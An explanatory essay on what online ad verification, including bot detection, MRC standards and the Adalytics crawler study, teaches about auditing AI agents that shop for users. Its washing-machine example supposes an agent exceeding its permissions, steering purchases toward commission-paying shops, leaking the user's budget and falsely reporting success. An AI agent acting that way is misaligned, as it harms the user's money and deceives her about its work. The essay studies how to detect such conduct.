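# What ad verification teaches about auditing AI agents that act for users

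## How online ads are bought and checked, and how AI agents compare

Ad verification checks whether online ads reached real people, appeared where those people could see them, and ran next to content the advertiser finds acceptable. Advertisers pay for these checks because they buy much of their advertising through automated systems whose work they cannot watch. A company that orders a million ads gets a report and a bill, but it does not see the ads being shown, and the companies that show them earn money from the sale.

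People who use AI agents are moving into a similar position. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers questions, an AI agent takes actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. Someone who asks an agent to shop for them sees the request and the agent's reply, but little of what happened in between. Economists call both the advertiser and the user principals, meaning people or firms on whose behalf someone else acts. The ad platform and the agent are intermediaries, which act for the principal and see more of the transaction than the principal does. In advertising, outsiders have long used test traffic, code inspection, comparison of records and investigation to try to catch misconduct by intermediaries. How much of that experience carries over to agents depends first on how ad buying works.

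### One impression, from page load to bill

The ad industry counts and bills most display advertising in impressions, each of which is one showing of one ad. Suppose a bank wants to advertise a savings account, and a woman opens a recipe page that carries ads.

Her browser requests the page from the recipe site's server. The request includes her IP address, which identifies her internet connection, and a user agent, a line of text that names the browser and operating system. The server returns the page with an empty ad slot and code to fill it. If the publisher has hired a verification firm, that firm's own code, called a "tag", may already be running on the page, but the bank sees neither the tag nor the exchange between the browser and the server.

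The page's code then calls a selling platform (SSP), the system that offers ad space for publishers. The selling platform sends a bid request, a short description of the slot and the visitor, to several buying platforms (DSPs), which bid for advertisers. Platforms on the open market generally use a common format for these messages, OpenRTB. The Media Rating Council (MRC) is a US industry body that writes standards for audience measurement and accredits firms that meet them. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) notes that OpenRTB recommends the IP address and user agent but does not require them, so a request can arrive without either.

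Each buying platform compares the request with what its advertisers want. The bank set its budget, top price and target audience in advance and does nothing more at this stage. The buying platform can also look the visitor up in a file or database that a verification firm supplies before it decides whether to bid.

An auction follows, and its rules affect the price. Winslow's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* reports that the MRC wants disclosure of the type of auction, how it determines the winner and the price, how reserve prices (the minimum a bid must reach) change over time, and whether the system uses advance information about bids and budgets. An auctioneer who knows the bank would pay up to $5 could raise the minimum to $4.90, and the bank would see only that it had won.

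The winning ad is then sent to the woman's browser. The bank's verification firm has usually embedded a tag in the ad, which runs in her browser and reads the IP address and user agent there, whether or not the platforms passed them on. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) notes that industry guidelines count an impression only once the ad has loaded and begun to render. Unless the publisher had its own tag on the page, no verification firm observes the visitor directly until the ad's tag runs, after the sale is complete.

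The last step is billing. The bank receives totals from the buying platform and a separate report from its verification firm, and the two may disagree on how many impressions it should pay for. In its help page *Invalid clicks*, Google promises not to charge advertisers for clicks it judges invalid, and to credit those it discovers after billing "where appropriate and possible". Google therefore both decides which clicks are invalid and sends the bill. The MRC tells accredited firms to remove known invalid traffic from the counts that buyers and sellers use for payment, but says it sets no rules for billing and has no insight into it. The bank therefore can't rely on a clean measurement report to show that its invoice is correct.

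### Invalid traffic, and why the MRC does not say "fraud"

Some impressions on the bank's bill will have reached nobody, because a program fetched the recipe page and the ad loaded as usual. The industry calls activity that should not be counted, for this or any other reason, invalid traffic (IVT). The Media Rating Council (MRC) first issued rules on IVT in October 2015, replaced them in 2020 and added to them in its *2024 IVT Interim Updates*.

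The Media Rating Council classifies invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. General invalid traffic is the kind a firm can catch with lists and simple parameters. It includes declared bots, whose user agents identify them as automated, because the industry keeps a shared list of them. It also includes visits from data centres where no people browse. At a minimum, firms must filter the addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that consistently produce invalid traffic. Pages that a browser loads in advance but nobody opens also count as general, as do ads that measure one pixel by one pixel.

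Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis, with several signals that corroborate one another and often a human analyst. This class includes bots that imitate human visitors; click farms, which employ real people to click; sites that give a false domain name in their bid requests to sell their space as that of a better-known publisher; and publishers that stack several ads in one slot so that only the top one shows. It also includes traffic from infected devices. An infected laptop may load ads in the background while its owner uses it to read the news, so a firm has to discard some of its visits and keep others. The MRC expects items to move into the general class as the industry learns to list them.

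The Media Rating Council (MRC) requires accredited firms to filter the general class of invalid traffic but only encourages them to filter the sophisticated class. In its 2025 memorandum, the MRC conceded that a material amount very likely goes undetected, but it gave no figure. In the 2020 standard, "material" generally means 5% or more of reported activity.

Verification firms must also disclose what share of impressions they could not judge. Suppose a firm tries to measure 100 impressions and gets full information on 80, partial but sufficient information on 5, and too little on the remaining 15. The MRC calls this a decision rate of 85%, and the firm counts the 15 as unknown rather than valid or invalid. A reported invalid rate of 2% is much less informative if the decision rate was 40%.

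These definitions deliberately omit the word "fraud", a legal term that implies intent, because the MRC holds that intent can't always be determined from traffic. A program that archives web pages, for example, isn't built to earn ad money, but it loads the ads on those pages, and its visits are worthless to the bank. Human visits can be invalid too. Google's *About invalid traffic* lists among its examples competitors who click on a rival's ads by hand to run up its costs. An advertiser should therefore expect different figures for fraud and for invalid traffic, and many disputes in the field come from mixing the two.

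### Checks before the bid and after delivery

Verification firms work at two points. In a pre-bid check, a platform looks up the visitor before anyone buys the impression. In a post-serve check, after delivery, the firm sorts what its tags recorded. The Media Rating Council requires post-serve filtering of general invalid traffic, impression by impression. It does not require pre-bid filtering, and in several cases advises against it.

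The MRC acknowledges that pre-bid filtering saves the bank from paying for bots' visits, but it worries that a refused bid is a signal. An operator who runs many bots with slightly different disguises can watch which ones still attract ads, and so learn how the detection works. Filtering after delivery doesn't give the operator that signal. Pre-bid filtering can also hide a bad site. If the platform quietly declines the bots, the post-serve report shows few bots there, and buyers lose the information that would have led them to drop the site.

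A pre-bid check is also only advice. HUMAN, a security firm that specialises in bot detection, answers queries from buying and selling platforms but does not stop any ads. DoubleVerify, one of the large verification firms, supplies files and databases to platforms, and to advertisers through their buying platform. It can block an ad from displaying after the sale if the client has turned on that feature. The platform decides which identifiers to compare, if any, such as the IP address, user agent or device identifier, and what to do with the answer. The MRC's audits of pre-bid products end at the file or database. So when an ad reaches a known bot, an outsider cannot tell whether the verification firm missed the bot, the platform ignored a correct warning, or the platform never checked.

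### Buying a washing machine through an agent

Suppose a user's washing machine has broken. She asks an AI agent to buy a new one for at most €600, no wider than 60 centimetres, with delivery by Friday, and gives it her address and permission to use her card. The agent reads reviews, compares shops and places an order. It then reports that it found the best value and that the machine will arrive on Thursday. The company that provides the agent earns commission from only some of the shops.

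A lot could go wrong without her noticing. The agent could steer her purchase, choosing a €580 machine from a shop that pays commission when another shop has an equally good one for €520. It could overcharge her by adding a fee to the price. It could exceed its permission, for example by accepting an extended warranty or opening a store credit account in her name. It could leak data, such as her €600 ceiling, which would leave a shop little reason to offer her anything at €540. It could report a success that never happened, such as saying it had booked removal of the old machine when the shop's form had returned an error.

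The user can notice some of these failures herself. The old machine is still there on Thursday evening, and the warranty appears on her card statement, if she reads it. She may never notice steering, because she ends up with a working washing machine either way. All of these failures can happen without anyone intending harm. A provider might never tell its agent to favour paying shops and might just connect it to the shops it has contracts with. The MRC's reason for preferring "invalid" to "fraud" applies here too: an auditor may be able to show that a purchase did not serve the user without being able to show why.

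| | Online advertising | Agent purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Advertiser | User who needs a washing machine |
| Intermediary | Buying platform, and the selling platform behind it | AI agent and the company that provides it |
| Seller | Publisher | Shop |
| Instruction | Campaign settings | Request, budget and permissions |
| What the principal gets back | Totals and a bill | The agent's message, an order confirmation, a card statement |
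| Check before the act | Pre-bid lookup | Approval step before payment |
| Check after the act | Tag in the delivered ad | Comparison of the order with the request |
| Outside checker | Verification firm | Agent auditor, where one exists |
| Body that checks the checker | MRC | Accreditor of agent auditors, where one exists |

### Where the likeness fails

Ad verifiers mostly check whether a visitor was human. That can be very hard to find out, but there is a right answer, and for a large part of the traffic the industry can get it from a list. An agent's auditor has to judge whether an act served the user. A list of bad products wouldn't settle that, because two careful shoppers with the same €600 could choose different washing machines, and the user may not have mentioned that she cares about noise. The two tasks differ most when the auditor is checking for steering. They differ much less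 for false reports of success, permissions and overcharging, and advertising is a better guide in those cases because the auditor can compare a claim with an order, or a payment with a limit.

Volume is another difference. The bank buys millions of nearly identical units, so it can measure rates. If 5% of a million impressions are invalid, it has 50,000 cases to study. A user delegates only a few tasks, each different from the last. If an agent fails one time in twenty, independently each time, she has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures in ten purchases (0.95 to the tenth power). Even if she could recognise every failure, she would learn little about the agent's failure rate from her own history. The provider could easily calculate that rate from all its users' records, but it is also the party being audited.

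An ad auditor's verification tag runs in the visitor's browser, outside the control of the platforms that arranged the ad sale. But if an AI agent runs on its provider's servers, only the provider has the full record of what the agent read and rejected. Each shop can see only the agent's visit to its own site, and a shop that lost the sale because it pays no commission may never have been visited.

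Advertisers are firms, many with measurement budgets, and they can spread the cost of verification over a whole campaign. No user will hire an auditor to check an AI agent's purchase of one washing machine, so someone else has to pay for the audit, and that party will have its own interests.

### When the agent is itself the ad traffic

The two settings also overlap. An agent that shops for a real person visits pages with ads, and the advertiser's verification firm correctly sees it as non-human traffic.

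For DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot?* (2025), one of the firm's researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, to find and buy body lotion. Comet reported dozens of clicks and searches on the way to checkout. Gilit Saporta, who heads DoubleVerify's fraud laboratory, said in MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* (2025) that agents sometimes load ads the user never sees, and that an agent stuck on a shop's page inflates the count of clicks and impressions. The washing-machine agent would produce the same kind of traffic.

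It is uncertain how much of this goes on, because no company sees the whole web and companies count different things. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Cloudflare's finding that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. Cloudflare's network serves millions of websites. Thales, a French technology group, put the bots' share at 53% and said they had passed the halfway mark in 2023. Most of these bots are not agents acting for users. HUMAN measured growth of 7,851% in a year for agents that click links and fill in forms, but that growth started from a small base. Agents remained a tiny percentage of traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a summary of the same HUMAN research.

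Verification firms classify agents under their existing categories of invalid traffic. According to *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026), HUMAN flags declared automation, including agents from every major provider, as general invalid traffic, and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. DoubleVerify makes the same split. When it announced its product for measuring agents, it classified sessions from Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser as invalid traffic (DoubleVerify, 2025). Integral Ad Science, another large verification firm, told the trade publication Digiday that it reports declared agents as general invalid traffic and not as fraud, so that advertisers do not pay for them.

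The agent's class therefore depends on whether it identifies itself, not on whether a person sent it. An agent that identifies itself falls into the same class as a crawler that collects text for training. One that works inside the user's own browser, on her own connection, may count as sophisticated invalid traffic or may pass for her. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, written soon after the launch of Atlas, describes the newest AI browsers as indistinguishable from humans in a website's logs.

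Publishers can lose advertising when their traffic is labeled invalid. Digiday reports that one mid-sized advertiser stopped all its spending with the online magazine Salon after Integral Ad Science flagged invalid traffic in a report. Justin Wohl of Salon blamed a spike in agent visits and complained that the buyer had also cut off the site's many human readers. An executive at Raptive, a company that works with publishers, had looked for the same problem and found too little agent traffic to worry about.

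Mark Zagorski, DoubleVerify's chief executive, wants a new traffic category for agents that act for real consumers. In AdExchanger's *Advertising’s Next Audience Isn’t Human*, he argued that "invalid traffic" no longer covers these agents, because they decide which brands get bought and advertisers should want to reach them. He has a point about the decisions, but it does not follow that an ad shown to an agent is worth as much as one shown to a person. DoubleVerify counted Comet's clicks in the lotion test but reported no comparison of what Comet chose with and without the ads. The company also sells the measurement that a new category would need.

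The Media Rating Council (MRC) has not ruled on whether "human-involved" agent exposure is valid. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026), from July 2026, listed such exposure among the grey areas of invalid traffic. Until the MRC rules, the 2020 standard applies, which gives non-human traffic as a leading reason to call traffic invalid. In July, the MRC expected to finish its AI standards in phases through 2026 and early 2027. By November, it had moved the first public draft to the first quarter of 2027 and the second to the middle of that year, without giving a reason, according to *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026).

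Publishers and shops are making their own rules. According to PPC Land, IAB Australia, an advertising trade association, recommends that publishers restrict live AI agents on ad-funded pages and that brands allow them on product pages. If everyone followed that advice, the agent shopping for a washing machine could read every manufacturer's description of its own machine but might never reach the ad-funded review that found the door seal leaking.

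## Tests of ad verification with traffic known to be automated

An estimate of ad fraud is only as good as the detector that classifies each visit as real or fake, a judgement advertisers pay verification firms to make. In one early study, White Ops (now HUMAN) and the Association of National Advertisers followed 36 large advertisers for 60 days. AdExchanger's *Fraud Vendors Share Impressions on the White Ops/ANA Bot Study* reports that bots viewed 11% of the display ads and 23% of the video ads. These figures include only the bots that White Ops recognised. If it missed half of all bot views, the true shares were twice as high, and its own data would not have revealed the error.

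A known-answer test avoids disputes over whether a visitor was human. The tester starts with visits whose origin is certain, for example because they come from a program built to visit web pages, and then checks how the verification firm labels them. If 100 bots visit and the firm flags 60, the detector's sensitivity, or the share of bots it catches, is 60%. The tester needs to see the firm's labels but doesn't need to know how the detector works, which firms keep secret from bot operators.

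### Shailin Dhar buys his own bots

Shailin Dhar, a fraud researcher who had worked at ad networks, ran such a test in 2016 and published it as *Mystery Shopping Inside the Ad Fraud Verification Bubble*. The trade publication AdMonsters described his method in an article that Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* reproduces in part. Dhar bought a website that nobody had flagged on the open ad exchanges, filled it with stolen content, and installed ad tags and several verification firms' tracking code. He then paid a disreputable seller for traffic from a botnet, a network of computers under one operator's control, sent it to the site, and compared the firms' verdicts.

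Dhar reported that Integral Ad Science (IAS) flagged 17% of this traffic and passed the other 83% as human. When he told the seller, he was told that IAS had got lucky and that the figure was usually around 5%. AdMonsters gave a figure of 14% for one of the best-known firms, which it did not name, and said the others did slightly better. It is unclear whether the 14% and 17% refer to the same firm.

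The result is damaging, but it shows less than it seems to. Dhar didn't run the bots himself, so his certainty that the visitors were bots rested partly on the seller's description. Sellers of this kind also compete on getting past the filters, and Dhar told Digiday that most buyers did not know about "robotic traffic that passes these filters deliberately". His 17% is therefore closer to a score on bots tuned to get past the detector than to a score on bots in general. Dhar also had a professional interest in the subject. He founded Method Media Intelligence in 2017 to carry on his campaign against ad fraud, according to Golden Drum's *Shailin Dhar*, a speaker profile from an advertising festival.

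Buying botnet traffic also has an obvious drawback, which is that the money goes to people who run botnets.

### Three crawlers and seven years of records

For a study published in March 2025, Adalytics, a company that analyses where brands' ads appear, collected records that three web crawlers had already made for purposes unrelated to advertising. A crawler is a program that visits pages automatically and logs what it receives, including any ads and the network requests that delivered them. The three sets of records covered more than two million websites and more than seven years, and every ad in them had been delivered to a bot.

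The first crawler belongs to HTTP Archive, a non-profit project that studies how web pages are built. It loads millions of pages a month from Google's cloud data centres, and its user agent contains "PTST". The trade body IAB Tech Lab has included PTST in the industry's list of declared bots since 2013, so a platform can recognise this crawler by checking its user agent against the list.

The second crawler, URLScan.io, checks web pages for security threats. When someone submits a suspicious web address, an automated browser opens the page and records what happens. By default, this browser presents itself as ordinary Chrome. A company supplied data from the third crawler on condition of anonymity. That crawler also presents itself as a human visitor's browser, and it sometimes connects through home internet addresses.

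In these logs Adalytics found ads from thousands of brands and public bodies, including Procter & Gamble, Pfizer and the US Navy. Code in the ads identified the platforms that had traded them, and many of those platforms had announced that they used HUMAN to screen out bots before bidding. Google had served hundreds of thousands of ads for healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, to bots running in Google's own data centres.

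Adalytics could also check the classifications made by one verification firm, IAS, which sells publishers a tool that checks visitors before the ad auction. The tool sends the page "fr=true" for invalid traffic and "fr=false" for valid traffic. This result passes through the visitor's browser, so crawlers logged it when they visited. On URLScan's visits to more than 1,200 sites between 2019 and 2024, the tool returned "valid" 77% of the time. For HTTP Archive's declared bot, between 2022 and 2024, Adalytics reports this rate as 17% in its summary and 16% in its results.

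The study has no such percentages for DoubleVerify or HUMAN. IAS's verdicts were the easiest for outsiders to read, but that does not make IAS the worst of the three. An audit of AI agents could have the same bias and find the most fault with the provider that discloses the most information.

The errors on the declared bot were unevenly spread. HTTP Archive visited the Washington Post's site every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and Adalytics lists "valid" verdicts in 22 of those 32 months. If the tool mislabeled about one page view in six at random, errors in that many months on one site would be surprising unless the crawler loaded many pages there each month. The way the site used the tool may have caused the errors, but that can't be confirmed from the crawler's log.

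The tool also gave conflicting verdicts within single visits. When URLScan opened the Swiss news site 20minuti.ch in March 2022, the page called the tool 57 times, and the tool returned "invalid" 40 times and "valid" 17 times for the same bot. The 77% is harder to interpret as a result, because a visit with both verdicts could count either way.

In other cases the tool correctly identified automated traffic, but the ad appeared anyway. In April 2023 URLScan visited Tripadvisor's Singapore site, and the IAS tool returned "invalid". Google and The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, then delivered an ad for Air New Zealand. The Trade Desk's code in that ad contained the phrase "charge-allIntegralSuspiciousActivity", which Adalytics took as a sign that the airline may have been paying for an IAS filter meant to avoid such visitors.

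In a small experiment, Adalytics set an ordinary Chrome browser to send HTTP Archive's user agent and opened several news sites. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal blocked the visit, while the Washington Post, the New York Times and Weather.com showed ads. So a publisher can block declared bots using only the list. The Arena Group, a publisher that blocks them, told Adalytics that bots usually made up 25 to 30% of visits to its sites and sometimes more than 40%.

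Adalytics listed caveats that some of the press coverage left out. It did not determine who was at fault in any example or why the ad was served, and it did not estimate how many ads are served to bots overall. It warned that a verification firm may correctly identify a bot and another company may ignore the result. Adalytics can also misread ad code, for instance when the web address behind an ad doesn't belong to the company that paid for it.

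### The replies

DoubleVerify, which later sued Adalytics over the study, published the most detailed response. It reviewed all 115 ad examples the study cited (DoubleVerify, 2025). It found no DoubleVerify tag or other sign of its measurement in 62 of them, and argued that these could not be used to judge its work. It matched another 43 to its own records and found that it had marked all of those impressions invalid after delivery. The data for the remaining 10 were older than its retention period.

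DoubleVerify's second objection was to the word "declared" in Adalytics's description of its study as the largest analysis of declared bot traffic in digital advertising. More than 90% of the examples came from URLScan, whose chief executive told DoubleVerify that announcing the scanner "would defeat the purpose of the tool". The trade publication AdExchanger made the same mistake and had to correct an article that described URLScan as self-declared. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the study for the Wall Street Journal, compared detecting the bots to recognising a sock puppet that holds up a sign saying it is a sock puppet. The comparison fits HTTP Archive's crawler, which identifies itself as a bot, but not URLScan.

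Adalytics did explain in its methods section that URLScan often presents itself as a normal browser, so DoubleVerify's complaint is mainly about emphasis. The complaint also doesn't affect the findings on HTTP Archive. DoubleVerify replied to those findings that it had run new tests and caught 100% of the traffic with PTST in its user agent, again after delivery.

DoubleVerify also disputed Adalytics's reading of the ad code. Many of the ads contained the phrase "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which suggests that the advertiser was paying for a pre-bid filter. DoubleVerify pointed out that the buying platform writes this code. In at least one case, the phrase appeared even though the advertiser had never turned on the filter and DoubleVerify had not charged for it. The firm found other ordinary reasons for a missing filter. Twenty of the examples included impressions from test campaigns,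 where clients often leave pre-bid avoidance off, and nine came from platforms that didn't support user-agent checks or hadn't activated them.

This is good evidence that many of the examples do not show a missed bot, but weaker evidence that advertisers got what they paid for. DoubleVerify assessed its own work using its own records, and it agrees that the platforms delivered the ads. Its main defence is that it later removes such impressions from the counts advertisers use to settle their bills, which helps only clients who buy the post-serve measurement. One ad buyer complained to AdExchanger that this defence assumed every client used both that service and the pre-bid filter, and said that anyone whose filter didn't work should stop paying for it.

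Integral Ad Science (IAS) objected in *IAS's Multi-Tiered Approach to Combatting Ad Fraud* (2025) that Adalytics had tested its publisher tag rather than the tag it supplies to advertisers. The publisher tag is designed not to block ads, and only IAS and its clients know which protections a campaign has switched on. In a later point-by-point reply, IAS stated that it had flagged HTTP Archive as general invalid traffic. It said it had put URLScan's visits either into one of the two classes of invalid traffic or into "reduced value inventory", a label for impressions that it marks for the advertiser's attention and may later reclassify as invalid. It responded to the contradictory verdicts by saying that outsiders cannot accurately interpret its internal decisions.

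IAS did not say how often it had flagged HTTP Archive, which is what the 16% figure concerns. IAS explains in its public guide for publishers that "fr" shows whether the visitor is a bot, so Adalytics did not have to guess its meaning. This weakens IAS's point about internal decisions, because a publisher that relied on the value as documented received the wrong answer, whatever IAS decided internally.

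The Media Rating Council, which accredits all three firms for some of their services, replied that its rules require them to filter known bots after delivery, not before the bid. It confirmed that PTST is on the list its auditors use to test accredited firms. It had not tested the individual examples, and its audits did not cover the IAS publisher tool. It could not check anything about the unnamed crawler but offered to investigate if Adalytics identified the crawler privately. The council criticised Adalytics for never asking it about its requirements and noted that Adalytics competes with many of the firms it writes about. The council planned to add some of the study's observations to its own testing.

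### One ad for T-Mobile

In February 2022, HTTP Archive's crawler opened a page on wired.com and received an ad for T-Mobile. The crawler ran in a Google data centre and sent a user agent that contained PTST. Wired appears to use the IAS publisher tool. The visitor was undisputedly a bot, but there are still several possible explanations for why it received the ad.

The simplest explanation is that a verification firm examined the visit and classified it as human. For AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, more than a dozen people in the industry suggested how a firm could make that mistake with such an obvious bot. One former IAS employee recalled that the company ran its bot detection on only half of traffic. The Media Rating Council found no sampling in any invalid-traffic service it audits, but the publisher tool isn't one of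 those. Others suspected that tables of IP addresses were out of date. In one of Adalytics's examples, platforms served a Hershey's ad to a bot in an Australian data centre, apparently because they thought it was in Delaware. No one had linked its IP address to a US location for nearly three years.

A firm might also have been asked about the visit without receiving the user agent, since selling platforms don't have to pass it on. One of AdExchanger's sources said that the Trade Desk's system couldn't accept or refuse an impression based on the user agent, even though its menus described the IAS filter as working at the user-agent level. If so, even an accurate list of declared bots would have been useless before the bid.

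The detection may also have worked, but a platform ignored the result. T-Mobile might not have bought a pre-bid filter, or might have turned it off. The platform might also have served the ad on purpose. In a statement for AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, a news report on the study, Google said it sometimes lets an ad through and filters it later, to avoid alerting bot operators or to gather more evidence. It said this applied particularly to undeclared bots, so it is a less likely explanation for HTTP Archive's declared bot. The Media Rating Council nevertheless thought that deliberate serving might account for a large majority of Adalytics's observations.

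Finally, T-Mobile may never have paid for the impression, or may have received a refund. Either could be true alongside any of the other explanations.

The crawler's log cannot separate these possibilities, because it stops at the browser. The following records could.

| Possible explanation | Record that would show it | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The verification firm called the bot human | Log of the query, with the identifiers received and the verdict returned | Verification firm |
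| The user agent never reached the firm | The same log, compared with the original bid request | Verification firm and platforms |
| A platform ignored a correct verdict | Log of the verdict received and the decision to bid | Buying or selling platform |
| The advertiser had no filter in place | Campaign settings on that day | Advertiser, buying platform and verification firm |
| A platform served the ad deliberately | Invalid-traffic mark with a time before delivery | Platform |
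| The advertiser did not pay in the end | Post-serve verdict, and the matching invoice line or credit | Verification firm, buying platform and advertiser |

All of these records would need to share an identifier for the impression. The Media Rating Council believed that the verification firms probably had their classifications of each of Adalytics's examples readily available, from both before and after delivery, and encouraged them to share these with clients and perhaps with the public. Doing so would settle the first row and part of the second, but it would not show what a platform did with the verdict or what the advertiser paid.

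A client of DoubleVerify showed AdExchanger log files in which the user agent of recent impressions contained PTST, so at least one paying customer's ads had been served to the declared bot. Adalytics reported that records from some advertisers suggested they had been invoiced for ads served to bots. It also noted that some brands and agencies never receive logs detailed enough to check.

If the bank from the savings-account campaign pays a small fee on each ad for a pre-bid filter and a larger sum for the ad itself, a refund for the ad would not show whether the filter did anything. Jay Friedman, who runs the ad agency Goodway Group, complained to AdExchanger that a verification firm's refund covers only the firm's own fee, not the cost of the media and data.

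### Why detectors let some bots through

A detector can pass a bot as human or flag a person as a bot, which is a false positive. Many detectors give each visit a score, and the firm picks a threshold above which it calls the visit invalid. If the firm lowers the threshold, it catches more bots but also rejects more people.

Suppose a site gets a million visits, 50,000 of them from bots. A detector on a strict setting catches 95% of the bot visits and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, so it rejects 47,500 of each. On a lenient setting, it catches 60% of the bot visits and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones, so it rejects 30,000 bot visits and 4,750 human visits. The publisher would much prefer the lenient setting, because it loses ad sales on every human visit the detector rejects. But the advertiser then pays for an extra 17,500 bot visits, unless somebody catches them later.

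IAS explained some of the URLScan verdicts by saying that, to avoid false positives, it confirms fraud only after suspicious impressions pass a threshold. It then blocks the traffic and adds the IP address to its lists. A scanner that keeps changing addresses could make many of its visits before that happens, which would explain at least part of the 77%.

One publisher, a DoubleVerify client, ran a test that raises the same problem. It wrote code that imitated URLScan's bots, sent them to its own sites thousands of times and found that DoubleVerify missed 21%. After the Wall Street Journal reported the test, DoubleVerify (2025) objected that the bots had not declared themselves and that it had not seen the methodology. It also quoted Antoine Vastel, a specialist in bot detection, who considered catching 80% of evasive traffic "a very good result" and argued that a filter that caught much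 more would risk turning away genuine visitors. Dhar, whom DoubleVerify also consulted, asked whether the publisher had tracked which advertisers bought those ads and whether it would refund them. Anyone who sends test bots to pages with live ads should be able to answer both questions.

The 21% for DoubleVerify and the 77% for IAS cannot be compared fairly, because the publisher tested copies of the bot on its own sites, while Adalytics used years of URLScan's records from many sites.

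Fear of false positives is a reasonable defence when a bot looks like a person, but a poor one for HTTP Archive's crawler. People do not normally browse with PTST in their user agent, so a firm that rejected every such visit would lose almost no human readers. Some people do browse through data centres because they use a VPN, which replaces their IP address with another. A bot-detection specialist told AdExchanger that this could not explain the failures on HTTP Archive, because its crawler never shares addresses with VPNs. The study's smaller figure, the 16 or 17%, is therefore more troubling for IAS than the 77%, which mostly shows that undeclared bots are hard to catch.

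Neither Dhar nor Adalytics could measure false positives, because all the traffic they studied was supposed to be automated. A detector that labeled every visitor a bot would have scored 100% in both tests. To expose such a detector, a tester would have to include visits by known humans, some on VPNs or unusual browsers.

### Why the study gives no fraud rate

Adalytics chose to include only visits from bots, so the 77% is not the share of ads that reach bots or the share of bots that advertisers pay for. A study of three crawlers cannot show how common bots are among all visitors.

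A simple equation shows what is missing. Let p be the true share of bots in the traffic, s the share of bots that the firm flags, and f the share of people it flags by mistake. The invalid rate that the firm reports is then

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

A known-answer test with bots estimates s, the share of bots a tool flags, but only for the kind of bot tested. Suppose a firm reports that 2% of an advertiser's traffic is invalid. If its tool flags 84% of bots, as the IAS tool did with HTTP Archive, and never flags a person, the true share is about 2.4%. If the tool flags only 23% of bots, as with URLScan, the true share is about 8.7%. But if it also flags 1% of people, the 8.7% estimate drops to about 4.5%. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the reported 2% is consistent with no bots. Real traffic also mixes declared crawlers with security scanners and botnets, and nobody outside the platforms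 knows the mixture.

The raw number of ads does not help much either. The Wall Street Journal reported tens of millions of ads served to bots over the seven years. That is small next to the more than two billion impressions that DoubleVerify alone says it analyses each day, but the count covers only three crawlers, none of which was trying to earn money from ads, and leaves out the bots that were.

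DoubleVerify estimated that, with its pre-bid filter on, known declared bots account for less than 0.03% of automated ad purchases. That figure may well be right, but it covers only the bots that are easiest to recognise, and it comes from the firm whose filter is in question. Ad buyers told the Wall Street Journal that they rarely ask for refunds because verification firms report so few bots. But a firm that missed most bots would also report few, so its clients would have just as little reason to ask for refunds.

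## Planted tasks and controlled experiments with AI agents

A tester who uses a known bot to test a verification firm knows what the firm should report. Some agent tasks also have a known right answer, as when the tester builds a small shop in which one product is plainly the best and checks whether the agent buys it. When several products would be reasonable choices, as with most washing machines, the tester has to run the task many times, change one detail between runs and compare the agent's choices.

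### Two hundred washing machines

Suppose a tester gives an agent the same request for a washing machine 200 times. (The numbers are invented.) Two shops stock a suitable machine. One of them pays the agent's provider a commission in 100 of the runs and nothing in the other 100, and the tester keeps everything else the same. The agent buys from that shop in 62 of the runs with a commission and 45 of the runs without one.

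Some of the gap of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, because agents vary their choices from run to run. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100, or about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 31 points. The commission very probably sways the agent, but the tester can't tell whether the effect is small or large. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 2,100 runs in each group.

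The agent bought from this shop 45 times when there was no commission, perhaps because the shop delivered sooner, so no single purchase there could have revealed the steering. If the commission never made the agent avoid the shop, about 17 of the 62 purchases happened because of it, but nobody can tell which ones. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that users may not see the options an agent passed over. Even a user who saw both shops would not know what the agent would have bought if neither had paid a commission.

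The comparison works only if nothing but the commission changes. A provider can arrange that by switching commissions off in a copy of its own system. This is harder for outsiders, but a shop could come close by joining and leaving the provider's commission programme in randomly chosen weeks.

A tester can learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) had one language model write travel recommendations and another play the traveller. The traveller considered the same flight and hotel twice, once with a message from a model that had been told it was selling for commission and once with a plain list of facts. A fixed rule converted the traveller's impressions into a yes or no. In 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when Alibaba's Qwen played the traveller. With Meta's Llama, it raised acceptance by 3.5 points, but too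 few answers changed to rule out chance. Liu then extended the Llama test to 270 pairs. The answers differed in only eight pairs, and in all eight the traveller accepted with the sales message but not with the list of facts. If the message made no difference, the probability of all eight changes being in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

Liu used cases close to the point where a traveller would change their mind, so these figures are not rates for ordinary bookings. The two messages also differed in more than commission. Only one was meant to sell, so an honest salesperson's enthusiasm might have produced part of the gap.

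### Shops built for the test

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent looks at the page, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including washing machines.

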